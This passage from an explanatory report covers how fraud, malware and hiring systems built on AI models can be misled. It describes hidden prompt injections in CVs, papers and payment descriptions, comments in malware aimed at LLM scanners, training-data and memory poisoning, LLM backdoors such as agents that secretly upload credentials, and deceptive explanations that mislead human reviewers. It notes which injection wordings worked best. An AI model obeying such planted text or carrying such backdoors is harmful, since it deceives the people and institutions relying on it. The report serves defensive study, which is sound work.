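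Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes adding similar comments to 100 scripts that Cloudflare had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. Just over half were for phishing. The researchers scattered between 1 and 1,000 comments through each script, in five languages, and asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls. Three were flagship models and four were cheaper models, but Cloudflare doesn't name them.

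Twenty comments barely changed the average detection rate, but detection fell from 90% to 67% for one cheap model and rose from 65% to 75% for another. With 1,000 comments, the average rose by about seven percentage points, and all three flagship models caught more scripts than they had with no comments. Cloudflare attributes this to the models beginning to treat so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

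Cloudflare puts more weight on the share of the file that the comments took up.

| Comments as a share of the file | Malicious scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 67.3% |
| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments in a large file can nudge a model towards a harmless verdict. But the rows of its table contain different mixtures of scripts, so file size may explain some of the difference between them. Even 1,000 comments can fill a quarter of a file only if the file is fairly small, and in a very large file they will usually take up less than 1%. Cloudflare's figures by file size show that the models did much better on small scripts than on large ones even before any comments were added.

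| File size | Scripts | No comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Within each size group, the comments made little difference. The largest fall in detection was seven percentage points, in a group of only three scripts. Most of the drop from 67.3% to 53.3% and most of the rise to 99% therefore probably reflect file size. The comments may have had a small effect on the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%, but the models missed more than four in five of those even without the comments.

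Hiding malicious code in a large file worked much better than trying to persuade the model, and it doesn't require writing anything to the model. The large files consisted mostly of harmless library code, which many programmers bundle with their own. No model could read more than 2.8 MB at once, so the researchers had to shorten every script over 3 MB, and in some cases the malicious part may never have reached the model. Cloudflare reports that models also missed malicious code they did receive.

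Cloudflare's experiment included no harmless scripts, so it doesn't show how many of them a model would wrongly flag while catching 99% of the malicious ones. Cloudflare also excluded malformed answers from its figures for comment share. At 1,000 comments, two of the flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer.

Cloudflare recommends deleting comments before the model reads a script. This takes little work and removes little that the analysis needs, because comments don't affect what the script does. Deleting comments would not remove Gaslight's fake messages, which are data inside the program.

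### Hidden instructions in CVs

In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI*, a 2025 study from the job site Indeed, Akdemir and Levy found hidden instructions in real CVs. In every case the text was in tiny white letters, which software can read but a recruiter would not see. Most of the examples they published are commands for the model to ignore its instructions and call the candidate excellent. They point out that some applicants may not have known about the text, because a third-party tool could have added it.

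The job site Indeed was considering using language models to score how well a CV meets each of an employer's criteria, from 0 (no evidence) to 4. Akdemir and Levy tested ten hidden texts, generated with Google's Gemini and then edited. They placed three copies of a text in each CV, between the work experience and education sections.

They tried each text on five OpenAI models with 24 combinations of prompt and output format, which gave 1,200 experiments. Each experiment covered 50 pairs of jobs and candidates, with 485 criteria in total. An attack succeeded if it caused a statistically significant fall in the share of criteria that the model scored 0. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, first over all 24 combinations and then for each model's least and most protective combinations.

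| Model | All combinations | Least protective | Most protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

The best defence put the CV in the user's message, marked it as untrusted, and surrounded it with warnings that this candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. Across the five models, 4% of attacks succeeded against this defence. Without warnings or marks, 34% to 54% succeeded, depending on where the CV appeared and the output format.

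The warning is false when the candidate is honest. Akdemir and Levy saw no harm from always using it with four of the models, but o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They left it to later work to test whether the defences make the scores less accurate overall. The zeros in the last column mean only that ten fixed texts failed against the best of 24 combinations.

The attack's success depended heavily on its wording. A text that combined an order with a claim that the chief executive had already vetted the candidate succeeded in 47% of experiments. A plain order to ignore the instructions, followed by praise, succeeded in 17%, and an appeal on behalf of a children's charity in 8%. In the Watchtower experiment, too, claimed authority worked much better than direct commands. Most of the real applicants had used direct commands, one of the weaker methods.

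This study counted an attack as successful if the text raised the scores across 50 pairs, whether or not any one applicant would have got an interview. All the experiments took place offline. The CVs prove that applicants try this attack, and the experiments show it can work on a poorly protected model, but neither shows that anyone got a job because of it.

### Papers and their reviewers

In 2025, some researchers hid instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise. It is hard to tell whether this helped them, because reviews are usually confidential and a reviewer who breaks the rules by using a language model has good reason not to admit it.

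The clearest evidence that hidden text affects real reviews comes from conference organisers, who used the same technique to catch reviewers who used language models. Library Learning Space reports that the organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers. If a reviewer gave a paper to a language model, the instructions prompted the model to put telltale phrases in the review.

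In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced that the conference had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers who were also authors had broken its rules on language models. According to *AI's latest casualty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the organisers detected 506 reviewers breaking the rules in total. They removed 51 of them from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because a model appeared to have written more than half of each person's reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, has also hidden prompts in papers.

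In this confirmed case, hidden text changed what models wrote in everyday use, with real consequences. Reviewers submitted the phrases even though they had good reason to remove signs of AI use. But the text came from the organisers and asked only for harmless wording. Adding a phrase hardly interferes with the task the reviewer has given the model, whereas an order to praise a bad paper conflicts with it, so a model may be more likely to resist such an order. The success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without being caught.

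### A transfer of two cents

The closest real case to the invented bank's payment reference involves bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers, whose app has an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test by their security company, Blue41, in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 with a crafted message in the description field. When the customer asked the assistant for an overview of recent transactions, it read the description along with the rest of the data and displayed a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

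The assistant's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude version of the message with high confidence but missed a subtler one that looked like ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme argue that a filter examining the description alone cannot reliably recognise such an attack, because the text becomes dangerous only when the assistant combines it with other data and writes an answer. They confirmed that bunq's subsequent changes fixed the problem.

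The test shows that an outsider could mislead a real bank's language model through a payment description, for two cents and without access to the customer's phone. It was a controlled demonstration, and it produced a false message to a customer rather than a lower fraud score or a false case note. Blue41 sells protection against this kind of attack, so it has an interest in publicising the danger, but bunq had to fix the assistant, which suggests that the weakness was real.

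### Why successes are hard to find

None of the malware, CV or banking cases includes a confirmed real decision in the attacker's favour. But organisations find these attacks in ways that would leave much the same record even if some had worked. Suppose 100 malicious files contain text aimed at an analyst model, and the text causes the model to classify 35 of them as harmless. If the security team investigates only the files that the model flags, it will find 65 attempts, all of them failures. The other 35 cases will be closed, and nobody will look at them again unless the malware causes visible damage. Even then, an investigator would have to work out that the text had caused the wrong verdict.

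Search methods are also more likely to find clumsy attempts. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that Talos's search tool looks through file metadata for traces such as embedded prompts and text written to fool AI scanners. The tool is much less likely to find a false but ordinary-looking note about what a function does than a comment that opens by addressing an AI. The filters in bunq's case had the same limitation.

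Attackers whose method works have reason not to upload it to a public scanning site, and companies they deceive have reason not to announce it. Evasion text that works could still spread quickly once it became known. Talos traced one piece of evasion text to a named instructor who trains security testers, and found it in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in an attack.

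Missing records are not evidence of hidden successes. Malware is also a fairly difficult case for the attacker, because a malicious program has to do something harmful when it runs, and its comments don't affect software that monitors its behaviour. Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, told Help Net Security that analysis by a language model needs support from such methods and from human experts. A CV has no behaviour to monitor, so its text is most of the evidence until someone interviews the candidate or checks a reference. A poor success rate against malware scanners is therefore weak evidence of how often the same trick would work in hiring.

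## What can poisoned data do that a single crafted input cannot?

An adversarial example affects only the case that contains it, whereas one batch of poisoned data can affect thousands of later cases. The attacker can also poison the data months before submitting a harmful payment. The payment itself may then contain nothing unusual for a filter to remove.

However, poisoning gives the attacker slower and less certain results than a single crafted input. A thief who changes the amount of a payment soon learns whether it went through, but one who poisons training data has to wait until the bank retrains its model, and may never find out whether the bank used the data.

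Poisoned data can enter through the training data developers collect, the bank's own past decisions when they become labels for the next model, and the documents or memories that an analyst model looks up.

### Data collected for training

The most direct way to poison training data is to change its labels. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of frauds that a model caught from 88% to 47%. Outsiders can rarely change labels, but they may be able to poison the data without doing so. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes email filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. In this attack, the attacker sends spam full of ordinary words, the recipient correctly marks it as spam, and the filter then treats those words as signs of spam in legitimate mail.

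Researchers call an attack "clean-label" if every poisoned example has a correct label. *SAGE* (2026) points out that these examples pass an inspection that would immediately expose a false label.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and Meyer (2020) attacked classifiers that learn from crowdsourced threat feeds, to which outsiders can submit files. The attacker gives harmless programs an unusual combination of feature values and submits them. The feed correctly labels them harmless, and the classifier learns that the combination indicates a harmless file. The attacker then gives malware the same combination so that the classifier will label it harmless. Severi and Meyer chose the values using explanation methods, which are meant for developers.

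One defence is data provenance, a record of who supplied each example and when. *SAGE* cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains that the dataset links to. A developer who had stored a digital fingerprint of each image could detect changes to the content. Provenance is less effective against Severi and Meyer's attack, because a threat feed accepts files from strangers by design, but it lets the developer limit how many examples each source contributes.

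### Backdoors and the 250-document study

In Severi and Meyer's attack, the combination of values is the trigger and the false "harmless" verdict is the backdoor. Backdoors also work in models that use tabular data. *CatBack* (2025) reports success rates above 80% in most of its tests on one tabular dataset. Developers often test a new model on a trusted holdout set of reliably labelled cases kept out of training, but this reveals a backdoor only if some of those cases contain the trigger.

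Language models learn from huge amounts of public text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few planted pages could still make a difference. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens.

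With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

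This does not show that an attacker could plant a low risk score as easily. A case note full of gibberish would not help a thief if the bank's system blocks transactions when it receives an unusable note. A planted score has to be well formed and override real evidence of fraud. It also has to survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test that, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors. According to Anthropic's own summary of the study, an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data.

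Later experiments planted more harmful behaviour. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned an agent to secretly upload the user's log-in details once the date reached 2026. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned an agent's pretraining text so that the agent would download and run an attacker's program, then gave it normal, clean post-training.

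| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poisoned stage | Poisoned examples | Success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | 250 | All model sizes |
| *MetaBackdoor* | Attacker's chosen output | Fine-tuning | 90 | 91% on average |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Secret upload | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 90% or more in many runs |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a program | Pretraining | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |

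Pallakonda and colleagues confirmed over 161 training runs that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when they made up almost half the data. But the number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the stage of training, so 250 is not a general threshold.

The 1.4% in the last row comes from a single training run, and a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the program. With 200 times as much poison (0.1% of the training text), the rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols and 92.7% when it was an ordinary-looking type of folder name. With the folder-name trigger, the rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest.

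The most effective documents were ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software update. They reached 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. A thief might publish web pages stating that banks use a certain phrase for payments they have already verified. A filter would have little to look for in such pages. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, which is a fixed string like a one-word verdict. They leave open whether an attacker can plant behaviour that has to adapt to its context, as a convincing case note would.

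The closest test of a planted score is *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5 and planted a trigger that earned the top rating. When the attacker could choose the examples and their labels, the average rating of the attacker's answers rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Poisoning 1% of the training data with a one-word trigger tripled the average rating. An attacker who could only add the trigger to texts that already deserved the top rating, which is closer to an outsider's position, raised the ratings by 20%.

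Even a change of that size could matter near a threshold. Lowering the risk score by a fifth would take it from 0.46 to 0.37, and the invented bank releases payments that score below 0.40. Tong and colleagues reduced the attack's success to nearly zero by averaging the parameters of separately trained judges, which takes little effort for an organisation that trains its own models.

### Poisoned explanations

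Poisoned data can also falsify an explanation while the model stays the same. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To draw it, software sets that feature to a value z in every record of a dataset and averages the model's outputs:

PD(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with the feature set to z)

The plotted effect depends on the other columns of the dataset. In the small fraud model, for payments of €1,000, a new device adds 0.19 to the score when the payee is known and 0.35 when the payee is new. If half of the payees in the dataset are new, the plot shows an effect of 0.27. Someone who marks every payee as known can reduce that to 0.19 without changing the model or the device column.

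In *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) automated this. One method makes many altered copies of the dataset, keeps those whose plots are closest to the attacker's target, and repeats. Another uses gradients, so it works only on models that have them, such as neural networks. On a synthetic dataset and on heart disease records, the methods could reverse the direction of a curve, whether it was rising or falling.

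They also measured how far the attack could move the plot for age in the heart data. On their scale, the average distance was 2 for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. They conclude that complex models are more vulnerable, but the single tree's result doesn't fit that pattern well. The attack assumes that a model's owner supplies the data for an audit, so an auditor can prevent it by drawing the plot from independently collected records.

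A backdoor can change the prediction and hide the reason at the same time. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, fine-tuned a model to minimise

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × D(h(x), r)

where h(x) is the feature attribution for input x, r is the attribution the attacker wants, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. For clean inputs, the training data keep the correct label and the original attribution. For inputs with the trigger, they contain the attacker's label and one of two attributions. A "red herring" points to harmless features, and a "full disguise" keeps the attribution that the original model would have given.

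Noppel and colleagues tested both attacks on images. For an Android malware classifier, they used only the red-herring attack, since an analyst would notice a "benign" verdict explained by malicious features. The backdoored classifier labeled malware as benign and its explanations highlighted benign features, so a reviewer who checked the score against the explanation would find them consistent.

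This attack requires control of the training process, so the attacker is probably an insider or the supplier of a ready-made model. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) has since proposed a defence that targets batch normalisation, a step that uses averages stored during training to rescale the values passing through a network.

### Past decisions as new labels

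A bank's fraud model usually learns from earlier payments. A payment that nobody reports as fraud becomes an example of a legitimate one. A thief can therefore add to the training data just by making payments.

Suppose a rare combination of phone, hour and type of payee has appeared in 20 payments, 2 of them fraudulent, a rate of 10%. A thief then makes 60 harmless payments with the same combination between accounts they control. The fraud rate falls to 2 in 80, or 2.5%, even though every payment is labeled correctly.

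The odds of fraud fall from 2:18 to 2:78, a factor of 4.3. If the retrained model's scores reflected the whole change, a payment that used to score 0.86 would score 0.59 and go to a reviewer instead of being blocked. One that used to score 0.46 would score 0.16, and the bank would release it. The attack needs only 60 payments because the pattern is rare. If the pattern had appeared 2,000 times with 200 frauds, the same 60 payments would have lowered the fraud rate only from 10% to 9.7%.

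The table applies some common defences to the rare pattern.

| Defence | Effect on the 60 staged payments |
|---|---|
| Waiting some months before using labels | Only a delay, because the payments remain harmless |
| Having staff check the labels independently | None, because the labels are correct |
| Counting at most 3 payments per account | The rate falls only to 6.25% if the thief has 4 accounts, but still to 2.5% with 20 accounts |
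| Counting euros instead of payments | Almost none of the fall remains if the staged payments are tiny, but all of it does if they match the originals in size |
| Testing the new model on a trusted holdout set | Detects the change if the set includes frauds with this pattern |
| Rolling back to the previous model | Undoes the change, once the bank has noticed it |

Delayed and independently checked labels help against a different attack, in which a fraudulent payment is labeled legitimate because the victim has not yet complained. Limits per source make the staged payments more expensive. Larger payments cost the thief little because the money goes to another of the thief's accounts. Rolling back the model also discards what it has since learned from honest customers.

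Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that spammers made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". Bursztein recommends limiting how much each user or internet address contributes, comparing a new model with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new model to pass a test on a curated "golden" dataset, but notes that limits on accounts and addresses have helped to create a black market in both.

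Another weakness in the labels helps an attacker who wants to raise someone else's score. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that a bank never learns the true label of a payment it blocks as fraud. If the bank records every blocked payment as fraud, its false alarms enter the training data and make similar false alarms more likely. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a simple remedy, in which the bank approves a control group of payments whatever their score. The bank then gets accurate labels for those payments, but it lets some fraud through.

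Insurers face a similar problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that this can teach a model the wrong signs of fraud. It recommends choosing claims at random, with a higher chance for those that look more suspicious.

In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) uses audits to decide which payments software may handle alone. Staff check a random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise approve or block automatically. For each range of scores, software calculates an upper bound on the error rate, adds an allowance for the age of the evidence, and automates the range only if the total is below a set limit.

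In simulations on three financial datasets, with no allowance for change over time, the method automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. Staff still had to examine 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of all cases, including the audits.

Random audits would give the bank reliable labels for blocked payments, but they would not expose the 60 staged payments, because an auditor would correctly pass them. Deng also proves that old labels cannot guarantee the current error rate unless we assume something about how fast that rate changes. A thief who makes harmless payments for months and then switches to fraud overnight violates any such assumption.

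Poisoned data can also mislead models that update continuously. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes planted data that look like a real new trend, so a model built to follow trends adapts to the attacker's data. Even if an expert recognises the data as planted, the attack has still taken up the expert's time.

An attacker can also poison a language model through user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who can only send prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes the false one whenever it appears. After training on hundreds of such votes, a 7-billion-parameter model repeated invented facts, including false financial news, in answer to ordinary questions. A payer cannot vote on the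 bank's case notes, so this attack threatens customer-facing assistants more than an internal analyst model.

### Retrieved documents and memories

If an analyst model looks up past cases, an attacker can mislead it without retraining it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software converts each stored text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the texts closest to the current case, and adds them to the model's input. A poisoned text must rank among the closest to the target case and lead the model to the attacker's answer.

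*PoisonedRAG* (2024) got models to give the attacker's chosen answer in 90% of attempts by adding five texts per target question to a database of millions of texts, and the defences it tested were insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question. The size of the database gives little protection because the model reads only the few texts that rank highest. The attacker has to guess roughly what the model will look up, which is easier for thieves because they write the details of the later payment themselves.

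At the invented bank, the thief could send a small, harmless payment with the reference "Monthly deposit, arrangement confirmed by branch". The bank would close the case as legitimate and quote the reference in the stored case note. Months later, the thief could use similar wording for a large fraudulent payment. The analyst model would look up the old note, which would seem to be the bank's own record of the arrangement. A prompt injection in the stored text would reach the model the same way.

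This makes checking a payer's claim against the bank's records a weaker defence, because the payer has now written part of those records. Data provenance can restore the defence, but only if the software labels each sentence with its author. A label for the whole case is not enough, since the bank wrote the note and correctly closed the case.

Security teams have a harder time because they need outside information. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a detector that compares network traffic with labelled past records, some of which may come from shared threat intelligence. The attacker plants records that closely resemble attack traffic but push the model towards classifying it as benign. The tests range from one or two planted records to 30% of the database. The proposed defence moves suspicious records down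 the ranking instead of deleting them, so real evidence flagged by mistake is not lost.

A model that relied only on authoritative sources would lack information when it matters most. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) notes that people often discuss a newly disclosed software vulnerability in public before authoritative evidence against false claims is widely available.

Some agents also write their own memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this in two steps. After session t, the system updates its memory, Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ), where τₜ is the record of the session and U is the system's method for storing it. Before the next session, the system retrieves the memories that seem relevant to the new request. An attacker who alters one tool result in one session can therefore affect later sessions, even if every request and tool result in them is clean.

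Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, hid text in documents and web pages to make assistants store false memories about their users. This worked in up to 99.8% of cases with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. These figures cover only the first step of the attack. A false memory does no harm until the system retrieves it and the model relies on it.

Some memory attacks are easier to stop than others. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would prevent it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences that check memories as the system writes them become much less effective when the attack goes beyond a plainly false entry, for example by combining several entries or staying dormant until a certain context appears. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026)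 found that defences against prompt injection only partly protect against memory poisoning, and that agents that store and retrieve more are more capable but also easier to poison.

In principle, rollback is simpler here than for a trained model, because the bank can delete a bad entry without retraining. But many memory systems summarise or merge entries, so a false claim can remain in a summary after the original entry is deleted. The bank would need to record which entries each summary came from and reopen the cases that the analyst model assessed while the false entry was in use.

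## Do human reviewers notice a misleading explanation?

At the invented bank, a human reviewer who works from the raw evidence can catch a fraud that the analyst model missed, but one who reads the model's case note first may repeat its mistake.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thief's reference text misleads the model in 10% of fraud cases and that reviewers miss 20% of frauds when they see no note from the model. If the note had no influence on reviewers, the model and the reviewer would both fail in 2% of fraud cases. If reviewers miss 60% of frauds after reading a false note, both would fail in 6%. To measure the actual miss rate after a false note, researchers have to give people misleading explanations on purpose.

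### Wrong answers with persuasive reasons

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) call this an adversarial explanation attack. They recruited 205 people from a US university and Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person saw 40 multiple-choice questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations, and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave a reason for each rating.

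The researchers had a language model generate arguments for the wrong answers and varied their reasoning (such as an analogy or a step-by-step argument), evidence (citations and statistics, a formal proof, or neither), tone (neutral, sympathetic or flattering) and format (plain text or visual emphasis).

Their main measure is the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in correct answers

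The gap is large and negative when people can tell correct from incorrect, and zero when they trust both equally. The trust-retention ratio is the first average divided by the second. The table groups the ratings by the reason participants gave.

| Reason for the rating | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Gap | Trust retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 | 99% |
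| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 | 78% |
| Trust in AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | +0.05 | 101% |
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 | −0.38 | 92% |

People cited the explanation as their reason for about 65% of ratings, whether the answer was right or wrong. The 99% in that row probably overstates the danger, because people who recognised a wrong answer could cite their own knowledge instead, and their ratings would then not count in that row. The 92% for all ratings is still high, but it is a fairer estimate.

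Participants trusted wrong answers less than correct ones on easy questions (a gap of −1.29), only slightly less on medium questions (−0.09), and slightly more on hard questions (+0.20). The gap also varied by subject. It was about −1 or lower in mathematics, law and history, but +0.34 in biology and medicine and +0.51 in business. The result on hard questions is a problem for the bank, because its software settles the clear cases and leaves the difficult ones to reviewers.

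The most persuasive explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy generally did worse. The best combination produced a gap of +0.91, but with 126 combinations and about 45 ratings for each, luck probably explains part of its lead.

Younger and less educated participants were easier to mislead. The gap was −0.14 for participants aged 18–24 and around −0.5 to −0.6 for those aged 25–64. It was −0.19 for participants with some college education and −0.59 for those with a master's degree.

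Fan and colleagues also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, but that depends on the measure. The few who strongly trusted AI rated wrong answers fairly high, at 4.61, but also had the largest gap between their ratings of wrong and correct answers of any trust group (−1.17). Those who strongly distrusted AI rated wrong answers 3.65 and correct ones 3.60, so their suspicion did not help them tell the two apart.

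Repeated exposure lowered trust only slightly, from an average of about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, and whether the previous answer was right made little difference. After participants had given low ratings to ten wrong answers in a row, their average trust in the next answer was close to 2. This may not reflect learning, since someone who gives every answer a low rating will also produce long runs of low ratings.

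The experiment measured reported trust, whereas a reviewer at a bank has to make a decision, can check records and may be held responsible for mistakes. The researchers also prompted the model to be persuasive and discarded the least convincing explanations. A thief who can write only a payment reference might get a less convincing explanation from the model. Fan and colleagues think the effect could be larger in more complex settings, such as under time pressure, but they accept that experts may respond differently.

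### How much the explanation adds

Fan and colleagues had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so their results do not show how much of the trust came from the explanations. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) included such a group among its 1,192 participants. Each person rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

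A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict therefore caused most of the harm, and adding the reason increased that harm by a little under half. Hiding the case note from the bank's reviewer would help, but a false risk score could still mislead them.

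Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive reasons. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a deceptive reason. Participants were less likely to believe a false headline when the reason, even if true, would not have supported the verdict, so Danry and colleagues recommend teaching logic. Logic lessons would not help much against "Deposit for flat, agreed with branch", which would be a good reason to release a payment if it were true.

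An explanation can also mislead people about a whole model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a bail model that used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote sets of simple rules that could match at least 97% of its decisions because other features are correlated with race and gender. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, after showing each student either the model itself or one set of rules.

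| What the students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with jail terms and missed court dates only | 88% |

There were only about ten students in each group, but the difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Six other students could query the model through an interactive tool, for example about how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. This suggests that auditors should be able to ask their own questions, though this tool gave accurate answers and a dishonest owner's tool might not.

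### Evidence from professionals

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

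| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the suggestions had not influenced the radiologists, the two columns would be about equal. Even the very experienced group made three times as many errors when the suggestion was wrong than when it was right. The product was simulated, and the suggestions were ratings without reasons, so a written case note might have a larger or smaller effect.

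Other medical studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals did worse with wrong AI advice than with no AI advice. It also reports that people defer more to AI as its output gets harder to check, and that explanations do not reliably prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

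*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports an encouraging result from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a medical language model called AMIE. They reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses, but supervising cardiologists usually caught such statements, and cardiologists with AMIE made fewer errors overall. However, nobody had designed the false statements to persuade, and the cardiologists often described them as mild. AMIE also corrected itself when questioned, whereas an analyst model misled by a thief's story may just repeat it.

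Expertise may help less when the AI provides written reasoning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on judgements about tutoring. When a wrong AI label appeared without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When the AI gave written reasoning instead, the two groups did not differ significantly.

There is less research on lending and security. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used a loan approval task, but its participants had little experience with loans. They relied more on the AI when its stated confidence was high, and a misled model's confidence can be as high as a correct one's.

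Security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) saw over-reliance on language models as a central concern. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 security analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. The most common purpose, at 31%, was to understand a command. If an intruder wrote the command, the analyst is asking a model to explain text that the intruder controls. Neither source measures how often analysts notice a wrong answer.

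### Ways to help the reviewer

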